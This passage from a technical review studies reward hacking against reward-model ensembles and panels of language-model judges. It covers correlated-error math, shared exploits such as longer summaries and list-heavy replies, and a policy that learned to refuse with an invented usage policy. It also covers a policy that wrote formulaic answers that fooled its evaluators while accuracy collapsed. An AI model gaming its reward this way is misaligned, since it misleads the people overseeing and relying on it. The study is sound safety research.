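| 220M, different fine-tuning | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220M, different pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

At 770 million parameters, the weakest penalty caused overoptimization with single reward models and with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but not with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. At 220 million, it caused overoptimization with all three. At 3 billion, none of the three showed overoptimization by this measure, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well at the weakest penalty (2.36 and 2.37).

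This measure probably overrates the policies, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues also judged the policies trained with the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still did better, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew.

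### Exploits that every member rewarded

The team then looked for habits that the policies had picked up in training and found five that ensembles did not prevent, even with different pretraining:

- Helpful replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the human comparisons were lists, whether people had preferred them or not. After training, about half of the policy's replies were.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.
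- The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries also left out more of the numbers, which makes a summary less likely to contradict its source.

Policies trained on individual ensemble members developed the same habits. On length and copying, the reward models had learned a real but mild preference from the data and extended it far beyond the data's range. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be uncertain about close decisions but can be confident and unanimous about examples far from their training data. For example, reward models that have all learned that longer is better can confidently agree in favor of a summary twice the usual length.

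### What correlated judges are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem in terms of variances. Suppose $J$ judges are equally good. Each has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of the errors includes $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the average:

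$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{(J-1)\rho}{J}\right)$$

If the judges were independent, the variance of their average would be $\sigma^2/J$. A correlated panel is therefore equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, two judges are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, five to 1.67 and ten to 1.82, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.

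*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On a test of choosing the better of two responses, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

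Using models from different developers makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges of product labels. It found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

These are correlations on fixed test items, and particular flaws can differ sharply between reward models. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave seven judges empty or nonsensical answers to 471 mathematics problems, along with the correct solutions. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from did so on only 13%. A third judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 kinds of bad answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy trained against it learned to exploit it. Taking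 the minimum score over a panel that included xVerify would stop almost all of these exploits. However, they are crude, and a judge that resists them may still share subtler errors with the others.

An exploit can also transfer to judges that took no part in training. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving a score. The policy learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. These responses earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning the small judge had learned to imitate. They also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash when the judge was GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the result is weaker evidence about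 unrelated judges.

### Why disagreement misses a shared error

Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all the judges share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement (the variance of the scores across judges) are then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

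The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula because it moves every score by the same amount. In the three-response example, suppose five reward models all give the exploiting response a score of 3. The mean and minimum scores are both 3, and the variance penalty is zero. Every combination rule under the third view then gives the same reward as a single model, so the true reward still peaks at update 32 and then falls.

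No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share. If the exploiting response really were worth 3, accurate reward models would produce the same scores. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every reward model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. To find the shared error, a developer needs either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave.

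Optimizing the mean score also increases the shared error more than the individual errors. At the penalized optimum from the first view, if quality and both kinds of error are independent and normally distributed, training raises each component of the mean score in proportion to its variance. With ten reward models whose errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the shared error contributes 0.5 to the variance of the average error and the individual errors contribute 0.05. The shared error would therefore account for about 91% of the overstatement in the final score, and the reward models' scores would differ from one another no more than before training.

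In real experiments, including Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, reward models disagreed more as training went on. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that reward models ranked responses less consistently over training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Individual reward models seem to make more errors on unusual text, so disagreement can still be a sign that the policy has started producing such text.

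### More search and more judges

Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on the harm a search can do. Suppose the tails of the average error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. If a developer samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score overstates the response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. (This excludes any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, since it can't affect the choice.) The chosen response falls short of the best available one by at most twice that amount.

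The table gives the bound on the overstatement, in standard deviations of one judge's error.

| Panel | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Ten judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Ten independent judges | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of judges only halves the variance of the error. Squaring the number of candidate responses then doubles the logarithm in the bound, which returns the bound to its value for one judge. These bounds are upper limits for a search over a fixed source of responses. They also hold when the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay well behaved given everything the search has already found. Policy training can break that condition by moving the policy towards text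 on which the judges are unreliable.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for policies. Suppose a developer trains $n$ reward models independently by the same procedure, averages their scores and finds the best policy under a KL penalty. The gap between the average score and the procedure's expected score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. By their bound from the previous section, the policy's true reward approaches a limit at least that fast. This limit is the true reward of the policy the developer would get by training on the expected score. If the procedure is unbiased, that policy is the same as one trained on the true reward itself. If the models tend to overrate the same responses, the expected score overrates them too, and averaging more models does not remove the error.

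Even in the unbiased case, the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using a hundred models instead of one reduces it by a factor of ten. In the three-response example with a penalty weight of 0.25, that would lower it only from about six billion to about 600 million.

### Four evaluators from different families

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* provides the clearest case of a policy exploiting a varied panel of evaluators. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on GSM8K problems. An evaluator read each solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?" without seeing the true answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "yes". When the policy served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when it trained on the true answers.

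The researchers then continued training well past that point. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The model wrote formulaic solutions, repeated the final answer, or described the answer as "the only logical conclusion". In one example, a customer had ordered $15 worth of food and needed to spend $18 to get free delivery. The model gave 12 as the answer before doing any calculations, then wrote sums that led to 12.

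To make the reward harder to exploit, they averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward from this panel, mentioned under the third view, kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Because the reward averages the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, one very low probability reduces it sharply. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16, the same as if all four had given it 31%. Four evaluators at 70% would produce a higher reward, −0.36. A policy therefore gains little from an exploit to which one evaluator gives a very low probability, which suggests that the evaluators largely shared the flaws it found.

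Showing a single evaluator some of the true answers worked better than adding more evaluators. With true answers for 1% of the training prompts, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10% it remained stable. The reward is logarithmic, which may help explain why so few answers were enough. Raising an evaluator's probability of "yes" from 90% to 99% increases the reward by about 0.1. If an evaluator that has been shown the true answer gives "yes" a probability of one in 10,000 for a wrong answer, the reward is −9.2, so one such case in a hundred can roughly cancel the gain from the others.

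### Why the ensemble experiments disagree

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues | *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How members differ | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining or fine-tuning seed | Model family |
| Basis for the scores | A gold model's labels | Human judgments | The evaluators' own opinions |
| Members during training | Fixed | Fixed | Three fixed, one changing with the policy |
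| Combination | Mean, minimum or variance penalty | Mean, median, minimum, or mean minus standard deviation | Mean of log-probabilities |
| KL penalty | None or small | Weights from 0.01 to 0.5 | None |
| Result | No overoptimization with a small KL penalty | Less overoptimization, but shared exploits | Accuracy collapsed |

The panel with the most varied members did worst and the one with the least varied members did best, so variety can't explain the difference between these results.

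How quality was measured probably explains part of it. A gold model is itself a reward model, so it may exaggerate the same mild preferences as the models trained on its labels, and such errors would not lower the gold score. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more hacking than evaluation with T5, which suggests this can happen. The favorable results with synthetic labels are therefore good evidence that ensembles reduce the errors of individual models, but weak evidence about errors the models share.

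The rule for combining reward models' scores seems to matter less when the models share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, and the mean was usually among the best. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on GSM8K, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers per problem. At least one of the answers was correct for about 37% of problems. The mean selected a correct answer on 10.0% of problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the disagreement penalty, and 7.5% for the best single model. With 120 test problems, none of the rules was reliably better than the mean. But this test used one weak generator and a short search, whereas Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules did better under heavier optimization with noisy labels.

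Longer training is dangerous mainly when nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point. The longest run by Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty and showed no decline, while the four-evaluator experiment used no penalty and collapsed. That collapse is good evidence that models from different families share exploitable errors, but it doesn't show that an ensemble would fail when combined with a KL penalty. The experiment also didn't test using the lowest of the evaluators' scores as the reward, or a panel that didn't include the policy.

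### Measuring shared error during training

To settle this, researchers would need to measure how strongly reward models' errors correlate on the responses a policy produces during training. Most existing measurements use fixed test sets or samples from an untrained policy, and the correlations could be much higher or lower on responses that training has selected for high scores.

Afrin and Shihab outline much of the design. The experiment would compare ensembles of reward models that differ in fine-tuning seed, in pretraining seed, or in architecture and developer. A fourth group would use models trained on comparisons from different people, to measure how much of the shared error comes from the labels. Researchers would train policies against each ensemble, combining its scores with both the mean and a cautious rule, with and without a KL penalty, and repeat every run with several seeds.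 At each checkpoint they would record the correlation between the reward models' errors, the disagreement between their scores, and the true quality of the policy's responses.

If the correlation between the reward models' errors stayed low as the proxy reward rose, larger and more varied ensembles could support much more optimization. If it approached 1, adding models would only delay the exploit. The most informative cases would be responses where the models agree but are badly wrong, since no check that uses only the ensemble's scores can find them.

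Errors that reward models share are hard to measure without an accurate outside standard. If researchers measure every model's error against the same noisy standard, the standard's noise looks exactly like a shared error. In a simulation where the models' average error had a variance of 0.625, using one noisy standard gave an estimate of 1.63. Measuring the errors against two standards with independent noise and taking the covariance gave 0.62. Published correlations have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, but their standard was another reward model, whose own errors would lower that figure.

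Two good standards for judging open-ended writing are hard to find. The scores of two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must have been unreliable on the latter. It therefore makes sense to start with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Even there, Afrin and Shihab could not certify a useful limit on the harm from 80 pairs of GSM8K answers because the bound was too loose. They estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.
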